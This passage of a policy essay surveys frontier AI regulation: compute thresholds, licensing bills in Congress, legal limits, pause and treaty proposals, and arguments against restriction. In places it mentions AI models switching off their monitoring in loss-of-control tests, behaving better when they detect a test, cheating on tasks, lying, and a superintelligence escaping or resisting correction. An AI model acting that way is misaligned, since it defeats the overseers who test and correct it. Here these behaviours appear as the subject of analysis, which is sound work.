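At that rate, a competitor could match the 2 × 10^26 model after eight months with 10^26 operations, the American threshold. After three years it would need about 9 × 10^24, below even the European threshold of 10^25. Computing power used to run a model after its release doesn't count toward these thresholds, although a model often does better when it has longer to work on a problem.

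Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the July FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it. A rising threshold keeps the rules on a few leading companies, which makes sense if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced. It makes much less sense if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that gets cheaper to build every year. Anderljung and colleagues saw compute as only an initial filter and expected regulators to refine it as they learned which training runs produce dangerous models.

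At Salvador's first approval gate, the regulator decides whether training may begin. There is no model to test yet, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's plans, tests of smaller models, and the security of the computers that will hold the weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, which would also make the smaller models a better guide to the next one. Most current proposals have no such gate. The July FRONTIER Act would require registration rather than a license. Before developing a frontier model, a large developer would have to give the government its name, owners and contact details and pay a fee, but officials could not turn it down.

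Once the model exists, Amodei would have an outside tester examine it for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automation of AI research that could speed up the other three. For biology, testers might give some non-experts the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. For loss of control, they might give the model a job and an easy way to switch off its monitoring, then see whether it does. Testers also need a version without safeguards, because anyone who stole the model would remove them.

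Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The July FRONTIER Act defines precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to society and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Under a rule that allowed at most a one-in-10,000 chance of such a catastrophe, the same model would fail because its risk is ten times the limit. Both rules require estimating a very small probability, which nobody can yet do reliably.

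Oversight has to continue after approval, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model and attackers keep getting around its safeguards. The July bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident put people in imminent danger. If the danger was serious enough, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would probably not cover unconnected people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

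### The proposals in Congress

The current bills grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Bullock thought it the best federal framework yet, except for its sweeping override of state law. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that audit AI developers. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

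The FRONTIER Act kept the private verifiers but put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing them. This official would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That is a heavy workload for an office that the bill creates in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out.

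Under the July text, only developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would propose its own testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would then examine the developer's records and staff, and report to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. A developer that refused access or failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice.

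If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. Verifiers would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so their main incentive to do good work would be the threat of losing their licence. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, calls FRONTIER "still a visibility bill at heart", which seems right apart from the Secretary's emergency power.

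The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and without warning if the danger was too imminent to give any. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to justify the order at the hearing, although an officer chosen by the Secretary could preside. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order's merits only once it was final, in the federal district court in Washington. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not simply because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

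The companies' proposals differ most on this power to stop a release. Anthropic would let the government block a deployment or deter it with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. It also wants protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, the evaluator cannot block a release, so a developer could receive a bad report and go ahead anyway.

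Anthropic's later lobbying made some supporters of regulation doubt the company's commitment. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law.

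In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted one bill to let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and consumer and safety groups asked the Senate in a joint letter for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

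By early December the House and Senate had bills much closer to those demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Trahan without Obernolte, with two newer proposals. The Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. The other is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

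| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Government agency or authorised private evaluators | Government can block or deter it | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Certified assessors | None for the evaluator | Overridden |
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
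| FRONTIER, revised | Licensed private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR | Licensed private verifiers | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block it | Stronger laws survive |

MONITOR is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as full licensing. Its difference from FRONTIER matters most when officials are slow or undecided, because MONITOR keeps a model unreleased until someone approves it, while FRONTIER's July text lets the developer release it unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies and cited social media as an industry that Congress had wrongly left to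 regulate itself.

The SAFE AI draft would apply earlier in development, requiring models to meet government standards before the company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties and due process, though it doesn't describe an appeal in the detail that FRONTIER does. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold in that time.

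The override of state law matters partly because of delays like this. FRONTIER's July text sets no separate start date for its override, so it would presumably apply on the day the bill became law. But developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For up to a year, states might be unable to enforce such duties before the federal ones began. The override covers state rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether that includes laws already in force. Ordinary accident law would survive, since the bill exempts state laws that don't single out AI developers. The December bills avoid the gap because they leave stronger state laws in place.

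### Can a test show that a model is safe?

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to elicit the behaviour is much weaker evidence that it can't. A better prompt, extra tools or some retraining may bring out an ability that testers missed, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every application, but approving any model whose tests found nothing alarming might give the public false confidence.

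An imperfect test can still be worth using. If ten of 1,000 releases would each lead to a $50 billion accident, a test that catches eight of them prevents $400 billion of harm. Wrongly delaying 5% of the safe models, at $1 billion each, would cost about $50 billion. The test would still be worthwhile if it caught only two of the ten, and would break even if it caught one. But if only one of the 1,000 releases were dangerous, a test with an 80% chance of catching it would prevent $40 billion of expected harm, less than the roughly $50 billion cost of the delays.

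The objection doesn't rule out licensing, but the case for it depends on how good the tests are and how common dangerous models are. Anthropic's answer is to start with a lighter approach and tighten it as testing improves. A licence can also require things that are easier to check than a model's hidden abilities, such as protecting the weights, releasing the model to a small group first, or keeping people in charge of AI research. These measures don't prove a model safe, but they limit the damage if the tests were wrong.

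The Institute for Security and Technology is more worried that Congress can override state laws immediately, while a testing system will take years to build. This argues strongly against an early override but only weakly against licensing, since a government that needs better tests has good reason to start developing them.

### Free speech and the need for a statute

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone publishes, which lawyers call prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law could meet similar resistance under the First Amendment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed free expression among the issues in the June draft that it would probably examine more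 closely.

The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting the code online as an export. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech, but let the government regulate what the code does if the rule serves a substantial purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

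Model weights look more like the DVD program than the encryption code, because programmers read source code to learn from it and nobody reads billions of parameters. Legislators can fairly easily present a rule about a model's ability to break into computers as a rule about what software does. A rule about how well a model explains virology is harder to defend, because the same explanation from a scientist would be speech. The July FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by excluding information that is already public. In *Garcia*, the suit against Character.AI, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

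A court could also strike down a licensing law because of its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to carry the burden of proof and ensure a prompt decision by a judge. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer could wait 45 days before any court considered whether the order was justified, although it could challenge the law's constitutionality sooner. If releasing a model is speech, this would probably not satisfy *Freedman*. The objection is stronger against MONITOR because it would require permission for every covered model, not just in emergencies.

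A US agency probably could not introduce licensing under its existing powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it takes a decision of great economic and political significance, and mandatory approval for frontier models would almost certainly qualify. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. President Biden's 2023 order used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report on large training runs, but it didn't require them to get approval.

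The government can still restrict some releases indirectly, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. FRONTIER's July text would prevent much of this. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the text's emergency orders. If a developer received an export order issued for that reason, it could ask a court to declare the order unenforceable.

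## The case for strict limits: pauses, caps and bans

Supporters of strict limits doubt that any developer could be careful enough to earn a license for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work, because nobody knows how to control such a system. They want governments to stop companies from building one until somebody does. Others, including some heads of AI companies, want development to continue more slowly.

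### Why a licence would not be enough

Training shapes a model's goals only indirectly, and nobody can read those goals from the model's weights or correct them by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues that developers have not solved even the easier versions of this problem. Users still talk models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. A regulator could test a superintelligent model but could not tell whether it would behave the same way once it could resist correction. Aircraft engineers can learn from crashes, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest AI failures to come only when people can no longer recover from them.

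A test before release might also come too late, because a dangerous model could escape or be stolen while the developer was still testing it. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, adds in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it. He also thinks controlling a superintelligence is close to impossible in principle, and compares the person in charge to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow the company's decisions or notice when someone rewrote the bylaws.

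The comparison assumes a gap as wide as the one between plants and people, which developers would presumably reach in stages. Dario Amodei and the supporters of a ban both accept that today's methods are inadequate for superintelligence, but they disagree about whether developers can learn to control each generation of models by working on the one before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, look inside them and hold them back. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

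### Why companies do not stop by themselves

Company leaders who think the danger is serious could stop, but none of them wants to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it.

Suppose two companies are competing for a $1 trillion market. They split it evenly if they move at the same speed, but a company that races while the other slows down gets 90%. Say the chance of a disaster that destroys both companies is 2% if both slow down, 10% if only one does and 12% if neither does. One company's expected gains are then as follows.

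| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | $490 billion | $90 billion |
| It races | $810 billion | $440 billion |

Each company expects to earn more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Each then expects $440 billion instead of the $490 billion it would expect if both slowed down, and everyone else faces a 12% chance of disaster instead of 2%. A law that slowed both companies would make both better off, which is why an executive can sincerely ask for a limit that the company won't adopt alone.

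The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. In the example, a company that slowed down alone would cut the risk to everyone from 12% to 10% and cost itself $350 billion. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, because recruits and customers start asking for them, and that it loses some of this influence if it falls behind. How much a company achieves by stopping therefore depends on how much its influence was improving its rivals' practices.

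### From a statement to a treaty

The best-known and shortest demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the statement's signatories, and the Center for AI Safety put the number of signatures at 50,000. The statement does not define superintelligence or explain how anyone would enforce the ban, which probably helped it attract people who disagree about the details. It also does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has called for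 a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Aguirre proposes to rule out superintelligence with hard caps on both the computation used to train a model and the rate at which an AI system can run. Limiting speed matters because a system that works a hundred times faster than its supervisors could make many decisions before they had reviewed the first. Among systems below the caps, Aguirre worries most about those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability, while systems that lacked one of the three properties would have a safe harbour. He calls these safer systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could deliver most of what people want from AI.

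MIRI's draft is much stricter. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which the American state laws begin to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could lawfully train another model on the scale of today's frontier models, although people could keep using existing ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university departments and small companies. The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or harder to monitor, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

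The United States and China would lead the council that runs the agreement. The halt might last for decades and would end only after conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The proposal acknowledges that no government is ready to sign the agreement, and suggests starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

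A moratorium on new data centres, the warehouses of computers on which developers train and run models, is a cruder limit that a single state or town can adopt. Existing data centres keep running, and a developer can build the next one across the border and serve the same customers. Many supporters of these moratoria are also more concerned about electricity prices than about superintelligence. In his June essay for Anthropic, Amodei describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI, and says AI companies should pay for the increases in electricity rates they cause. Moratoria might slow the whole industry if enough places adopted them, but they would restrict computers for running hospital software as well as those for training dangerous models.

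### Slowing down without stopping

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, had made the same point in June, when he told CNN that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported.

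The blog Noahpinion breaks the letter's case into three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, automating it would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept the danger and still reject a slowdown, for instance because it might let China take the lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for a slowdown. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with China. Government help matters for the agreement between companies because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those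 dangers. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, would use the time to better understand how models work internally, give independent auditors practice, and prepare for biological attacks. Amodei's point about weak models could also count against a very long halt now, if the worst problems appear only in models that nobody would be allowed to build.

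In November Amodei proposed a law under which a significantly stronger frontier model could not help improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The delay is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. The same law would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

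A little arithmetic shows what a waiting period can do. Suppose developing the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help, and a new model makes the work s times faster. If the developer has to wait w days before using the new model, the next one takes

w + (180 − w)/s

days, because work continues at the old speed during the wait. If the new model doubles the speed, the next generation takes 90 days with no wait and 135 with a wait of 90 days. The law delays it by 45 days, half the length of the wait. If the new model makes the work ten times faster, the next generation takes 18 days without a wait and 99 with one. A waiting period is therefore mild while AI gives only modest help, and becomes a real speed limit if progress starts to run away.

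Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström calculates that six generations of 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days, and calls the offer inadequate. His figure assumes that no research happens during the waits. If research continued during the waits and each new model doubled its speed, six waits of 14 days would add only 42 days, and six of 90 days would add nine months. Even nine months is less than the year or two that Amodei thinks is needed, so his plan relies on the agency to extend the waits, on the other rules to hold models back, or on both.

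| Proposal | What it limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Aguirre's caps | Computation for training and for running AI | Until science and government can manage stronger systems |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades |
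| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
| Anthropic's own rule | The same use of its own new frontier models | 14 days per model |

### What counts as self-improvement?

A ban needs a clear definition of the AI it prohibits. A law against AI that surpasses people at every mental task would not cover a system that surpassed them at all but one. It would also be hard to know before training whether a planned model would meet the definition, and by the supporters' own argument, it may be too late once the model has been trained.

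Laws against self-improvement have a different problem, which is deciding what counts as self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and picked the best results. If such uses count, the law forbids ordinary work at every frontier developer, but if they don't, a company could let agents do almost everything as long as one employee nominally approved the work. Amodei agrees that self-improvement is a spectrum. AI has helped write the code that filters training data for years without controversy, while a model that built its successor without any human understanding would be at the far end.

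The waiting period partly avoids this problem, because for a fixed time it keeps a new model out of all research aimed at making AI more capable. But someone still has to decide which models are significantly stronger and which research the rule covers. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic exempts safety and security work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure will be tempted to call it safety work. Evaluators inside the company could at least look at what the research was for.

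Computation is much easier to define, and Aguirre wants any outright legal ban to have a similarly clear boundary. He would leave the unclear cases to regulators.

### Counting chips

Compute limits look enforceable mainly because so few companies can make the hardware. According to Aguirre, ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia design them. Unlike software, these chips can't simply be copied. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. A large cluster of chips is also hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town.

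The chips themselves could help enforce limits. Aguirre describes a way to check a chip's location, in which a station sends the chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips in an approved group, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to stop working unless their owner regularly received a new electronic permit.

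Supporters of limits disagree about how much of this works today. Aguirre writes that current chips already contain the hardware for a first version, and that companies could report usage without showing anyone their data or models. MIRI's team thinks such remote methods are immature. An owner could refuse the necessary software updates, and inspectors can't check a chip if they don't know where it is. Under its draft, inspectors would therefore visit data centres, and intelligence agencies would search for chips that companies have already bought. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because the US and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

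The ban on research would be harder to police. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out what they were doing. In the United States, a rule against publishing mathematical ideas would raise a more serious free-speech problem than requiring a licence to release a model.

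These measures would let governments monitor researchers and control computers, and an authoritarian leader could abuse those powers. The paper acknowledges this risk but argues that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a handful of people at one company might control superintelligence. That argument is convincing only to readers who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now in return for protection from a distant danger.

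### Cheaper training and published weights

Unless the ban on research held, training would need less and less computation, which would undermine a chip-based system. MIRI's draft says the computation needed falls threefold each year, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 16 chips, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of progress, the same capability would take a twenty-seventh of the computation, and the 16 chips could reach it in about 27 days. The run would still need approval because it would exceed 10^22 operations, but inspectors would not be monitoring it.

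Governments could lower the limits each year, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and why a cap on chips alone is better at delaying dangerous systems than at preventing them.

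Published weights are a second gap. The draft lists two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, that took four to five times as much computation to train as it would allow. Nobody can recall the copies, and gpt-oss-120B runs on a single powerful chip. People could also improve such models with a little extra training, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Both take far less computation than training a frontier model from scratch.

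MIRI's team would reply that these models aren't superintelligent, so a treaty could still prevent the worst outcome. But that is true only if the halt begins before anyone publishes a model capable of catastrophe. Once such a model exists, the team says, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, with far more intrusive checks. Many supporters of slower development do not want to ban open-weight models. In July 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated such a ban, according to the programmer and blogger Willison.

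### The competition with China

The prisoner's dilemma between companies also exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If so, American companies would probably lose their whole lead if they alone slowed down for one or two years. Some of China's progress may depend on distilling American models, in which case Chinese developers would slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

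Amodei wants to protect the American lead by tightening controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States keeps its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI, and another in which Chinese companies catch up. The company thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety in the first. But China may be reluctant to let inspectors into its data centres while the United States is trying to keep it behind.

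Supporters of a ban think countries are racing to build superintelligence because they wrongly expect the winner to control it. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and China has the same reason to stop as the United States. Leaders in both countries would then have no reason to cheat, as long as each side believed the other had reached the same conclusion. But leaders who thought the winner could keep control would still be tempted. Under MIRI's draft, a country that broke the rules would face diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally unspecified efforts to disrupt its project. That might work against a small state, but if the offender were China or the United States, it could lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

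The US and China have so far agreed on very little that inspectors could check. In September 2026 they took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

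The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends in a report on the employees' letter that the two countries use their official dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. That would leave the decision to slow down for later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. That may be right in practical terms, but a general limit would still need clear authority from Congress.

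### What a delay would cost

Opponents of a pause point out that people will die while they wait for better medicine. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million preventable deaths.

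Supporters answer that extinction would kill everyone. Among eight billion people, 30 million deaths are equivalent to about a 0.4% chance of extinction, so a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to cut it by 7.5 points. If the risk is 10%, the figure on which MIRI's draft rests much of its case, the halt would have to remove three quarters of it. If the risk is only 1%, no halt longer than about two years and eight months would be justified, even if it removed the danger completely. Counting future generations would justify much longer delays.

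Supporters also dispute how much the world would lose from a pause. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using current models and develop specialised ones, and Aguirre expects such tools to speed up medical research without general-purpose systems that act by themselves. If specialised tools could deliver half the benefit, the world would lose half as much from a delay. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and governments could end the halt early if researchers solved it.

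## The case against restricting AI models

Some writers oppose any law that restricts AI models, from the licensing bills in Congress to a long pause, the most drastic restriction proposed. Most of them accept that people can do serious damage with AI, but they would rather punish that damage and prepare for it than let officials decide which models the public may use.

### What officials cannot know

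In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because millions of people each hold a small part of the knowledge the planners need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without any planner having to find out which of them can manage without it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI, where legislators would have to guess how models will develop and how people will use them, and then write those guesses into law. Dickinson draws on Adam Thierer, whose 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* criticises policy based on fear of hypothetical worst cases. Thierer wants people to be free to try new things by default, with legal intervention when harm appears.

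Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that legislators designed many of the thresholds in AI law before developers began building reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have failed to cover models that were plainly at the frontier. Dickinson adds that American agencies are slow to correct such mistakes because changing a rule requires so much procedure.

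Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that AI is poorly suited to the kind of approval used for drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a trial can measure its risks, but a model has to respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. Lyons would rely instead on developers, who know their models best, and on lawsuits, which gradually show which designs injure people. The article's main example is Anthropic, which, without any legal requirement, found Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests, held the model back, and gave a few companies access so they could fix their software.

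But Lyons also argues that even developers can't predict how their models will fail. They may know more than officials and still not know enough to release a model safely. Hayek's argument is also incomplete here, because prices reflect the costs that buyers and sellers bear, not the harm to the victims of a pandemic. And a few developers, scientists and government agencies hold most of the knowledge about whether a model can help make a pathogen, whereas Hayek's argument concerns knowledge spread across millions of people. His argument is stronger against detailed rules on how to design a model than against simple ones, such as a duty to guard the weights.

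Waiting to regulate a technology also has a problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. A strict law at that point might have dealt with the dust but not with the car's larger harms, which people understood only after they had built their cities around it.

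Both sides can use that story. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this would favour laws with an expiry date, and keeping a new model on the developer's servers rather than publishing its weights.

### Regulating what people do with AI

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, notes that electricity, aviation and teenage drivers are risky too, and that the harder question is where the risk arises. Many AI risks seem to arise from how a model is used. A bank that unlawfully turns down borrowers because of their race breaks the same law whether it used a frontier model or a spreadsheet. A model needs medical oversight when it diagnoses cancer, but not when it writes a birthday poem. Governor Newsom used a version of this argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026),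 he said the bill would set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

Ball also wants prosecutors to enforce existing law against fraud and other crimes, but doubts that this is enough, partly because of cost. Many laws on AI uses, such as Colorado's 2024 act, require businesses to assess risks before anything has gone wrong. If 200,000 businesses each spent $5,000 a year on this paperwork, that would total $1 billion. Safety rules that cost five frontier developers $100 million each would cost half as much in total.

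The other reason is scale. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds a day, or about 3.7 million a year. If one investigator could close 50 cases a year, the police would need 73,000 investigators. The developer might prevent most of the frauds with one good safeguard, but a law that applied only to users would give it little reason to build one.

Existing law also leaves a gap when AI models cause harm during development. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies that led, in summer 2026, to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so there were no customers to prosecute, and American hacking law generally applies only to people who break in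 intentionally. MacCarthy and Beier want rules that directly govern research and testing.

A legislature also can't write a separate rule for every use of a general-purpose model. As Dickinson argues, broad laws such as the one against fraud cover new methods, but punishment after the fact does little to stop someone planning a mass killing.

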